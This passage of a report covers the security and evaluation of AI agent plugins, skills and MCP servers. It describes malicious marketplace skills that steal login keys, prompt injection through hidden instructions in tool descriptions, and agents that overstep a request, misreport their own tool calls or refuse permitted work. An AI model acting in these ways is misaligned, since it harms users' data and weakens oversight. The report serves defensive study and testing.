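An agent under these rules could search a hundred messages, read twenty approved pages and clear out the folder without asking first. It would prompt the user only before writing to someone else.

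## Recheck plugins after they are listed

A rule based on a plugin's risk class is reliable only if the class is accurate. The class describes the plugin as it was when someone examined it, and the developer may change the plugin the next day.

### Why a class expires

According to *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company locks a remote plugin's list of tools at submission, but every call still goes to the developer's live server. The model may therefore receive an approved description of code that no reviewer has seen.

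Many hosts don't even freeze a tool's description. Shen and colleagues note that MCP hosts don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of their servers' original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%.

The official MCP registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to detect these changes. It does record each server's description, packages and web address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed at least one of the three. The most worrying changes were in 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) that had moved to a different domain under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

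The outside pages that some skills rely on can change too, and some marketplaces link to skills stored elsewhere. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which a stranger could have taken over. ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, has less of this risk because it distributes the files itself.

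Sometimes the host changes while the plugin stays the same. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, point out that the same skill text can have different powers in different hosts. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic began letting some subscribers have Claude operate their computers, according to its *Release notes* (2026). A skill that tells the agent to complete and submit a form might only have produced a draft before that update, but could submit the form afterward.

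Fixing the version prevents some of these changes:

| Change | Does a fixed version prevent it? |
|---|---|
| New code or instructions in an installed package | Yes, if it also fixes the package's components |
| New tool description | Yes, if the host keeps the reviewed copy |
| New code on a remote server | No |
| Server moves to another domain | Only if the host also fixes the address |
| New text on a page that a skill refers to | No |
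| Host gives its agent new abilities | No |

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends fixed versions for live systems and a full security review of every update. If a developer using Anthropic's API doesn't specify a version, the agent runs the latest one, so any colleague who uploads a new version changes what live agents do. However, fixing the version also delays security fixes until somebody reviews them.

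### What marketplaces saw in 2026

OpenClaw appeared in January 2026 and became popular within days. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, as *ASTELD* (2026) recounts, and attackers soon did. Many of their skills installed programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Several organisations counted the malicious skills, most of them security vendors, which sell protection against such attacks:

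| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi Security (vendor) | 341 | 2,857 |
| By 5 February | Antiy CERT (vendor) | At least 1,184 | – |
| Mid-February | Koi Security (vendor) | 824 | Over 10,700 |
| Early 2026 | Snyk (vendor) | 76 | 3,984 |
| 31 May | ClawHub's automated review | 206 | 67,453 |

The share falls from 12% in the first row to 0.3% in the last, but the counting methods differ too much for the figures to show a trend. Snyk's report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), includes only cases that a person confirmed. Its researchers didn't have time to check every skill they had flagged, and they counted republished copies separately. The May figure rests on a language model's verdicts and comes from *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw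 Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA. The origin of the 824 is also disputed, since *ASTELD* credits it to Bitdefender, another vendor, and Koc and colleagues credit it to Koi.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the 1,184 malicious skills came from only twelve accounts, one of which published 677. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish would have made this campaign harder to run, even without a better scanner.

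Attacks continued after ClawHub began scanning in February. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported additional malicious skills there in June, two of which stole data from Macs. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test skill that a security company changed after it passed review that same month.

In August the vendor Zenity Labs described real attacks of this kind on skills.sh, a marketplace run by Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills under similar names, waited for people to install them, and then added instructions to steal login keys. Zenity reported over 1.7 million installations of one family of skills. The figure doesn't count unique users, so it doesn't show how many people lost anything, and some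 installations presumably came before the attackers altered the skills. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but copies stayed on users' machines until users deleted them.

### Who scans, and since when

The marketplaces' own pages describe quite different coverage:

| Service | What it scans | Since | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Every published skill, with daily rescans | February 2026 | Blocks malicious skills and puts a warning on suspicious ones |
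| skills.sh | Over 60,000 listed skills | 16 February 2026 or earlier | Hides malicious skills from search and warns before installation |
| Claude Enterprise | Third-party skills and plugins that members upload or edit | 6 August 2026, in beta | Blocks those that fail and puts a caution on uncertain ones |

OpenClaw uses VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, along with its model-based code analysis. It started in February, according to The Hacker News (2026). Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* names three outside companies as its auditors, and an audit published on skills.sh (2026) has the February date shown in the table. OpenAI's automated scans check remote tools directly from the developer's server.

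Claude's Enterprise scan has been on by default since October for customers who hadn't chosen a setting. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* lists what the scan leaves out, including MCP servers and anything an organisation installed before turning the scan on. Skills that developers upload through the API aren't covered either.

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) objects that companies on the cheaper Team plan don't get this scan, while Microsoft scans every extension for its VS Code editor free of charge. The objection is fair for skills that employees bring in themselves, but weaker for plugins from Anthropic's public directory, because Anthropic scans those before listing them.

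### How many alarms are real

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that 1% of plugins are malicious and that a scanner catches 90% of them, with false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 plugins:

malicious plugins caught: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Most of the scanner's alarms are false, even though it is right about most plugins, because there are 99 harmless plugins for every malicious one. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on that ratio. If 12% of plugins were malicious, as in Koi's first count, about 71% of the same scanner's alarms would be real. If 0.3% were malicious, as on ClawHub in May, about 5% would be real.

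Real scanners can raise many more false alarms than this. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, where they work. It produced 276 findings rated high or critical. They read all of them and found nothing malicious. Seven findings accurately described risky settings or habits, and the other 269 (97.5%) were false. Some of the false findings came from skills that quoted a typical attack to warn the agent about it.

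They also planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner caught nine. That matches the hypothetical scanner's 90%, though ten skills written by the testers are a small sample. The scanner would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, or 38%, which doesn't match the hypothetical scanner's false-alarm rate. If 1% of plugins were malicious, only about 2% of alarms would be real at these rates. Alfred and Bob had turned off SkillSpector's optional language-model analysis, and turning it on might have changed both rates. They treat a block as a request for a person to review the item.

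Xiong and Zhang got figures that looked much better when they compared three ClawHub scanners with the judgments of two human reviewers. Depending on the scanner, 51% to 75% of alarms were right, although the scanners caught only 22% to 61% of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged. But the reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved a person's attention, which is a much broader category than malware. The published rates imply that about 39% of the skills in the test fell into that category. If only 1% had, about 3% of the alarms from the scanner that caught the most such skills would have been right.

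Scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive permissions and risky instructions. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. This isn't an independent test of either scanner, because ClawHub's verdict takes both results into account. ClawHub rated another 37.8% of skills "suspicious", meaning that someone should review them before trusting them. A marketplace that combined these warnings into one count of "dangerous skills" would mostly count skills with broad permissions.

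A second check can remove many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues used a model to recheck 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, comparing each skill with the software project around it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious, and the check cost about a cent per skill. Two people inspected 18 of the projects and judged all of them harmless. But the model read only short extracts, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, so this check is better for deciding which alarms a person should review first than for declaring a skill safe.

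### When to review again

Reviewers can't recheck everything by hand, and they can't predict well which plugins will change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If a different set of servers changed each day, more than a third would have changed within a month:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

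The measured share was 11.9%, because the same few servers kept changing. Even so, Bharti found that watching the most active servers works poorly. A reviewer who rechecked the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of later description changes among servers already listed. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, and about half of all description changes came from newly listed servers with no history.

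Bharti recommends rechecking a plugin whenever the cryptographic fingerprint of its description no longer matches that of the reviewed version, and rechecking the whole catalogue periodically. About two descriptions per 1,000 entries changed each day in the registry. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) counted 49,562 records there in October, so at the same rate reviewers would face about 100 changed descriptions a day. This estimate covers only the registry's short summaries, and changes to the tools themselves would add to it.

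A workable schedule could look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Code, instructions or a tool definition changes | Keep the reviewed version where possible and examine the differences |
| A plugin gains a tool or a wider permission | Assign a new class and ask for consent again |
| A server changes domain or owner | Hold its calls until someone has confirmed the move |
| A host gains an ability | Reclassify the plugins that could use it |
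| Someone reports harm | Suspend the plugin first, then investigate |
| No trigger for three months | Repeat the review |

Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 shows how the second trigger can work. Until July 2026 it could only read and search. It then gained tools that send email and change files, but an administrator must consent to the new permissions and turn the tools on before anyone in an organisation can use them.

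New listings need a second review soon after the first. Among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed, half first changed on the day they were published and three quarters within a week. A marketplace could keep a new plugin in a cautious class for that week and then review the current version. The periodic review will also find servers that no longer work. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. A server that can't be tested should go back to "unknown".

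For each review, the marketplace should log the plugin's version, fingerprint, tool definitions, server address and outside components. It should also log the answers that determined the plugin's class and the abilities the host was assumed to have. Without the fingerprint, nobody can later tell whether a user ran the reviewed version. Xiong and Zhang also propose showing users the date of a review and whether a person or a program carried it out.

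### Withdraw a class and tell users

When a class turns out to be wrong, the marketplace should mark the affected versions, stop new installations and notify every host that uses its classes. A host can then block the plugin's calls or return to the last good version, which Anthropic advises companies to keep for this purpose. Any exception an administrator has granted should also end. Anthropic's scan handles this by applying "Allow anyway" to a single version and scanning the next one again.

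The August attacks showed that removing a listing isn't enough. Microsoft uninstalls a blocked VS Code extension from users' machines, and a host could do the same with plugins. If a plugin only changes class, for example because it turns out to send data to an outside service, pausing it and asking the user again would be better.

The notice should list the affected versions and dates, what the plugin could access, and what the user needs to do. If a skill may have copied login keys, the first instruction should be to replace them, because deleting the skill doesn't stop an attacker from using the copied keys.

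## Use the classes to test models

How strict a rule should be depends partly on the model. A host has less reason to ask before every deletion if the model almost never deletes the wrong file. Evaluators measure how often a model makes such errors by turning each category of risk into test cases, running the model on them and counting the failures.

### From a category to a test case

To test how a model uses tools that can make changes that are hard to undo, the evaluator has to state a specific behaviour, such as "when the user asks the agent to delete old drafts, it deletes nothing else", because "handles destructive tools carefully" is too vague to test. The test needs a tool (delete_file), a folder with some files worth keeping, and an ordinary request. It also needs something that makes the failure likely. A signed contract with "draft" in its file name would test for mistakes. A note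 in which a stranger tells the agent to empty the folder would test for prompt injection, and it belongs in a separate case because the two failures have different remedies.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this for skills in *SkillSafetyBench*, starting from 30 categories in six groups. They chose everyday tasks that could plausibly carry an attack, then altered the skill's instructions or the files around it and left the user's request harmless. They made 155 cases from 47 tasks and wrote a program for each case that looks for evidence of one unsafe act. Three experts reviewed every case and checked whether it belonged in its category.

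Even a tool's name can change a test's result. One older benchmark includes an attacker's tool named DNSPoisoning, which reveals the attack. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, gave such tools neutral names, such as DNSConfiguration, and kept the attacks and scoring the same. The attack success rate rose by 11.67 percentage points against GPT-5-mini and 13.21 against Claude Haiku 4.5. On another benchmark, replacing neutral names with threatening ones lowered the success rate against GPT-5-mini by 11.00 points, but neutral names matched to the threatening ones in length and format produced 8.54 points of that drop. On a third, renaming barely changed the rate. An evaluator should therefore run each case under several ordinary names and report the spread of results.

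### Simulated tools and real ones

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, tested agents without using real accounts by having GPT-4 simulate the tools' results. It covered 311 tools and nine types of risk in 144 test cases. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the users' requests were harmless but left out important information, so an agent could do damage by guessing.

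*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu took about 15 minutes where a real sandbox took about eight hours. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported to be real risks, so nearly a third were doubtful.

Most later benchmarks run working tools in isolated environments. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues catalogued up to March 2026, only one used a model to simulate the tools. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a real browser, command line and file system, along with local copies of web services. Its 356 tasks fall into eight categories, including data loss, privacy breaches and financial loss. Among runs that reached the risky point, agents behaved unsafely in from 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini).

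However, between 35% and 49% of runs never got that far, often because the agent couldn't log in or find its way around a website. This can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Runs that reached the risk | Unsafe share of those | Unsafe share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.2% | 52.6% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1% | 62.8% | 32.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer across all runs only because it failed at more of the tasks. A more capable version could do more harm even if it were just as careful.

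### What counts as a failure

A test should record the attempted call, the completed call and the harm separately, because the attempt shows how the model behaves, while the harm also depends on the host and its rules. For example, suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to email a customer list to a stranger. The agent may attempt the call and have the host block it, complete the call but attach an empty file, or send the list.

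Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked runs with both a program that inspected the final state and a model that read the whole run. For o3-mini, the program found unsafe outcomes in 32% of the runs that reached the risk, while the model found unsafe behaviour in 73% because it also counted failed attempts. But in about 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, the checking model labelled the run safe even though the program had found actual damage.

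In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also separated agreeing to an attack from carrying it out. They wrote 600 cases, 100 for each of six families of attack, and tested five models on them. In the text test, the model could only describe what it would do, and another model judged whether it had gone along with the attacker. In the sandbox test, the model had working tools, and a program checked for harm. Without protective instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rates (9.0% in the text test and 0.5% in the sandbox) and Kimi K2.5 had the highest (44.2% and 11.3%).

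Matching the two tests case by case, with and without protective instructions, gives a less reassuring result:

| Result of the text test | Matched pairs | Harm in the sandbox | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went along with the attack | 1,834 | 56 | 3.1% |
| Did not | 10,166 | 291 | 2.9% |

Passing the text test on a case barely predicted whether the same model would do harm in the matching sandbox case. The two tests used separate runs and different prompts, so this doesn't prove that the judge misread the answers. It is still a strong reason not to approve an agent based on a chat-style test.

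Testers also can't rely on an agent's own report, since it may omit or misdescribe the calls it made. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, therefore judged 2,579 runs from the record of tool calls and the final state, and found that 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Some failures, such as misleading advice to the user, don't leave such clear evidence. *COPEX* (2026) uses a program to judge cases that the record can settle, and a model to judge those that depend on the meaning of the answer.

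### Harmless twins

A model that refuses every request would pass all of these tests. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks measured only safety, and just one explicitly tested for needless refusal. Each dangerous case therefore needs a harmless counterpart with the same tools and steps. In the folder example, the user might ask the agent to delete the signed contract because the company keeps the original elsewhere, and an agent that refuses would fail the test.

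Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built four versions of each task: plainly harmless, permitted but risky-looking, forbidden but routine-looking, and openly harmful. They tested 17 combinations of model and host on 4,000 tasks, with a model simulating the tools as in ToolEmu. The two middle versions separate the systems best:

| System | Permitted, risky-looking tasks completed | Forbidden, routine-looking tasks handled safely |
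|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

A test that measures only safety would score GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 equally, although Kimi K3 did twice as much of the permitted work. An agent may leave a task incomplete because it lacks the skill rather than because it refused needlessly. The plainly harmless version of a task helps to tell the two apart, as do labels like those in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which distinguish justified refusals from needless ones. If the rule for a class requires the user's consent, the agent is right to stop and ask, and the test should supply an answer so that the agent can continue.

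Evaluators also need to run the original task without the attack. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) lacked this comparison, so its results can't show whether the attack or the software caused some runs to end in errors. Jin and colleagues made the comparison on 60 cases, using GPT-5.4 in Codex. The agent completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one.

### How many cases a category needs

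*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) presents an MCP benchmark with six risk categories: running commands, injecting code, leaking sensitive information, abusing outside communication, misusing files and bypassing permissions. The researchers divided these into 16 subcategories and wrote 32 cases. In each case, the user makes an ordinary request, and one tool's description contains a hidden instruction. An attack counts as successful only if the researchers find its effect in the sandbox, such as a new file or a request in a server's log.

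They ran every case five times on eight models from 2024 and 2025. The average success rate ranged from 72% against Qwen3 32B to almost 100% against GPT-4o. The agents usually completed the user's request as well, so a user would have had little reason to be suspicious. Some agents noticed the damage afterwards and tried to undo it, which could be missed by checking only the final state.

These results show that older models were badly exposed to poisoned descriptions. Suppose a newer model passed every case. With 32 cases over 16 subcategories, each subcategory has two on average. If the model's true failure rate in a subcategory is p, its chance of passing n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

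(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

A model that fails 78% of the time would still pass both cases one time in twenty. Running each case five times doesn't fix this, because the repeats show how consistent the model is on those two cases and reveal little about others. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Cases per group | Failure rate still possible after a clean result |
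|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 16 subcategories | 2 on average | 78% |
| Jin and colleagues, 30 categories | 4 to 7 | 53% to 35% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 8 categories | About 44 on average | 6.6% |
| Tian and colleagues, 6 families | 100 | 3.0% |

To get the bound below 5%, a category needs 59 cases without a failure:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Testing all 16 subcategories this way takes 944 cases. A subcategory with one failure needs 93 cases in total for the same bound, and a bound of 1% takes 299 cases without a failure. Few evaluators can run that many cases for every subcategory, so they should use most of their cases on the classes where a failure would be hardest to undo. A tool that moves money needs far more than the two cases that may be enough for one that sets reminders.

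The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand and had a model produce variations that kept the same basic challenge. If only the original 80 count as independent, each category has ten on average, and the bound rises from 6.6% to 26%. Attackers weaken the guarantee further, since they can keep trying until they find a case the evaluator didn't think of.

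### What an average hides

Liu and colleagues report that attacks against Qwen3 32B succeeded 72% of the time on average, but attacks that ran commands succeeded 15% of the time and attacks that leaked sensitive information succeeded 98% of the time. The exact figures are doubtful, because the researchers also report rates of 56% and 69% for the two ways of delivering the attack, and no weighted average of those gives 72%. Still, this discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between the categories.

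Two systems can also have the same average and different weaknesses. In Jin and colleagues' tests, these two combinations of model and host both failed 33.5% of the cases:

| Kind of failure | MiniMax-M2.7 in Codex | GLM-5.1 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts misleading material | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeds its authority | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Runs through compromised software | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Produces corrupted or leaking output | 22.2% | 44.4% |
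| Leaves unsafe changes behind | 57.7% | 38.5% |
| Relies on poisoned sources or components | 15.4% | 19.2% |

A company whose agent sends reports to customers has reason to prefer the MiniMax combination, while one whose agent keeps a long-term memory has reason to prefer the other. Each row covers only 25 to 27 cases, so chance may explain some of the differences. The host also matters. GLM-5.1 failed 50.3% of the cases in Codex, so a model's result in one host may not hold in another.

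An average also counts an unnecessary notification the same as a transfer to the wrong account unless the evaluator weights the cases. According to Li and colleagues, only two of the 40 benchmarks weighted failures by severity. Even if the cases are weighted, hosts need the failure rate and the number of cases for each class because they attach their rules to classes. An evaluator can report the result for the worst class beside the average.

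### Benchmark tools and deployed tools

A good score is useful to a host only if the benchmark's tools resemble the ones its users install. Afsar compared the 2,766 tools from the random registry draw with the tool descriptions in BFCL v4 and UltraTool, two benchmarks of how well models use tools. Neither benchmark measures safety, but a safety benchmark could have the same problems.

| Collection | Tool records | Exact repeats | Near-duplicates among the rest |
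|---|---|---|---|
| Registry draw | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% |

Exact repeats are partly deliberate, because a benchmark can reuse one tool in many tasks, but counting 8,726 records as 8,726 different tools greatly overstates the coverage. In the registry draw, all near-duplicates were within single servers, such as similar tools for listing and creating the same items. In BFCL, almost all were in separate tasks, so tasks that look like independent tests aren't quite independent. UltraTool had fewer near-duplicates than the real tools, so near-duplication isn't a fault of invented tools in general.

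Afsar compared the wording of descriptions and didn't run any models, so the study can't show how much a score would change on deployed tools. The registry sample is also an imperfect standard. It covers only servers that run on the user's machine and start without a login, which leaves out most tools connected to private accounts. It also gives unused tools the same weight as popular ones.

An evaluator can correct for a different mix of tools by weighting each class by its share of real calls:

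expected failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of calls in class i and fᵢ is the failure rate measured for that class. Suppose a model fails 2% of tests with reading tools and 20% of tests with writing tools. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, the model's average failure rate is 11%. The expected rate is 3.8% for an agent that makes 90% of its calls to reading tools and the rest to writing tools, and 18.2% if those shares are reversed.

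This corrects the mix of cases but can't make easy cases harder. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* warns that its scenarios come from published attacks, so a model may score well partly because its training data included similar ones. Cases the evaluator keeps private are a better test of how the model will handle a new attack.

### Compare results across taxonomies

Suppose a hostile web page makes an agent send a customer's file to a stranger. Tian and colleagues, who sort mostly by how the attack arrives, would classify this as indirect prompt injection. Vijayvargiya and colleagues sort by harm, so they would call it a privacy breach. Liu and colleagues have a category for abuse of outside communication, but they tested only instructions hidden in tool descriptions, so their results don't cover attacks from web pages. Readers therefore can't convert one benchmark's rates into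 another's by matching category names.

Results carry over between benchmarks when one category lies wholly inside another and both benchmarks define failure the same way. An evaluator could combine Liu and colleagues' cases on unauthorised emails, web requests and uploads into one result for tools that send information out. But an evaluator couldn't tell from a single rate for sending information out how the model handles email.

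Two benchmarks that test for the same category of risk can give very different results, so they shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, two of which, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test for prompt injection. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every case on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. The researchers regard the AgentDojo scores as evidence of real weakness, but scores this extreme need independent replication before anyone relies on them. Across all four benchmarks, the models' rankings agreed no better than chance, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Ten of the models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so its scores did little to rank them.

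Benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still follow instructions from a hostile web page. An apparent pattern can also result from the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a comparison of seven models could show a trade-off between two kinds of safety that did not persist among 18 models.

Evaluators could make later comparisons much easier by publishing the result of every case, labeled with how the attack arrived, which tool properties it used, what the agent attempted and what harm followed. A host could then regroup the cases under its own classes and see which classes contain only a few cases.

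## Use the classes in public oversight

Evaluators choose which tools to give a model, but public bodies have to find out which tools agents have in ordinary use and who is responsible for the damage those agents cause. A shared classification could help them describe agents in the same terms as the companies that sell them, record incidents by type of tool, track where agents gain the power to act, and attach duties to particular kinds of tool.

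### Descriptions and incident reports

Different companies may train an agent's model and build its host, third parties may write its plugins, and an employer may connect those plugins to its own accounts. NIST suggested in 2025 that shared tool categories would let an agent's developer tell the companies that build on it what its tools can and can't do. A hospital that wants a scheduling agent could then ask every supplier whether any tool returns patients' records or sends messages to people outside the hospital, and compare the answers.

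Incident reports are harder to standardise, because the official US definition of an incident leaves out many failures of agents. NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, covers events that occur "without lawful authority" and jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability. In a March 2026 reply to a NIST consultation, Anthropic gives three examples that it believes the definition misses:

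- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every email that fits either.
- An agent without an email tool passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters that it may read.

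In each case the agent stays within its permissions, so it arguably acts with lawful authority. Deleting the emails still causes a loss of availability, so the email example fails only one part of the definition. The salary example fails both parts because the agent had permission to read every document it used. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports in its digest of the replies, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, that Microsoft made a similar objection.

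NIST may update the guide, SP 800-61. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and lists this update as future work.

If reports recorded the properties of the tools involved, an analyst would file the calendar example under tools that can send information out. That could prompt someone to check other calendar tools, while filing the report under "calendar" or "email" might not. The report would also need to list the session's other tools and the host's settings, because the same tool might have been harmless with other tools or settings.

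To compare classes of tools, public bodies need to know how often agents use each one, as well as how many incidents involve it. Forty incidents with email tools and four with payment tools could mean that email tools are more dangerous, or only that agents use them far more often.

### Where agents gain the power to act

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute is the largest attempt at such a measure. It drew on the Smithery registry, two well-known lists of servers, and GitHub projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. A model removed documentation and unrelated code, which cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, and treated downloads as a proxy for use.

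| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

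Action tools are still only 36% of published tools, but they account for most downloads because developers increasingly install servers that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Agents are therefore gaining the power to act mainly in places that nobody designed for them, such as ordinary websites, where a tool's author can't restrict what they do.

Software and IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service together make up 18% of the tools but 5% of server downloads. The download counts probably overrepresent programmers, because they are the people who install servers from npm and PyPI. On Smithery, which also counts the use of remote servers, the share for IT tools was about 80%.

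The direction of the shift towards action is more certain than its size. Stein had downloads only for whole servers, and counted each one as a use of every tool on the server. Suppose that 100 people install a browser server with 20 action tools and five reading tools, and another 100 install a search server with one reading tool:

action share = (100 × 20) ÷ (100 × 25 + 100 × 1) ≈ 77%

Only half of the installations gave an agent any power to act, but the method gives a figure of 77%. The method therefore gives large servers more weight than small ones, regardless of how people use them.

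The 13 most popular servers on npm received 79.3% of all downloads there, and Stein acknowledges that errors in classifying a few such servers could affect the results. A public body that repeats the study could check the labels on those 13 by hand, which would take little time and remove much of the doubt.

### The trial on payments

Stein tried the method on payments together with the Bank of England. Financial authorities worry that agents will make risky transactions, such as cryptocurrency transfers, on a larger scale, with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse them. A model gave each server one of five levels:

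| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Show information, such as invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example on a blockchain |

This scale is more useful to a financial authority than the general category of "action", because each step brings the agent closer to moving money on its own. It is also harder to apply. Six human checkers agreed with the model 83% of the time, but the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42.

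The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein reads this as an early sign of autonomous payments. But public tools of every kind multiplied over the same months:

payment servers: 1,578 ÷ 47 ≈ 34 times as many

all public tools: 177,436 ÷ 4,888 ≈ 36 times as many

The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment servers grew about as fast as everything else. The caption of Stein's chart also describes the count as servers with "any tools for payments", which could include some that only display invoices. The 34-fold increase should still matter to an authority worried about the total number of agents able to pay, even if other tools grew as quickly.

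The method's main benefit is early warning. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Stein recommends using public tools to decide where to look, then asking regulated companies for interviews or model providers for usage data. Interviews can cover private systems and identify who uses an agent, but they take a lot of work and may come months or years after a tool first appears.

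For payments, the next step would be to measure what agents do with the tools. Stein proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions, whether they concentrate in one market or at one time of day, and how closely they move together. Those figures would help show whether a bank run was becoming plausible, which a count of servers can't.

### What the monitoring misses

The number of installations doesn't show how often a tool is used. A developer may install a payment server and try it once, while a company may use a single installation a million times. npm and PyPI also don't count copies that a company stores on its own systems, connectors built into a chatbot, or servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out, rather than what companies rely on.

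Private tools are missing from the data. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system will probably write its own tool and not publish it, so the tools with the highest stakes may be the least visible. For this reason, Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. That is fair for the number of tools but not for the percentages, since private tools could raise or lower the share of tools that can act.

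The study also doesn't track changes to servers. For servers created before October 2025, Stein collected the documentation once, on 1 October. If a server began with only a search tool in January and gained a payment tool in August, the study counts it as a payment server from January. If servers tend to gain such abilities as they mature, the early figures are too high and the true increase was steeper than reported.

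The location of users is also uncertain. About half of the downloads with a known country came from the United States, but the country is based on the internet address of the computer that fetched the package. A British company that runs its agents in an American data centre would probably count as American, so a national regulator can't treat the figure as a measure of use by its own citizens.

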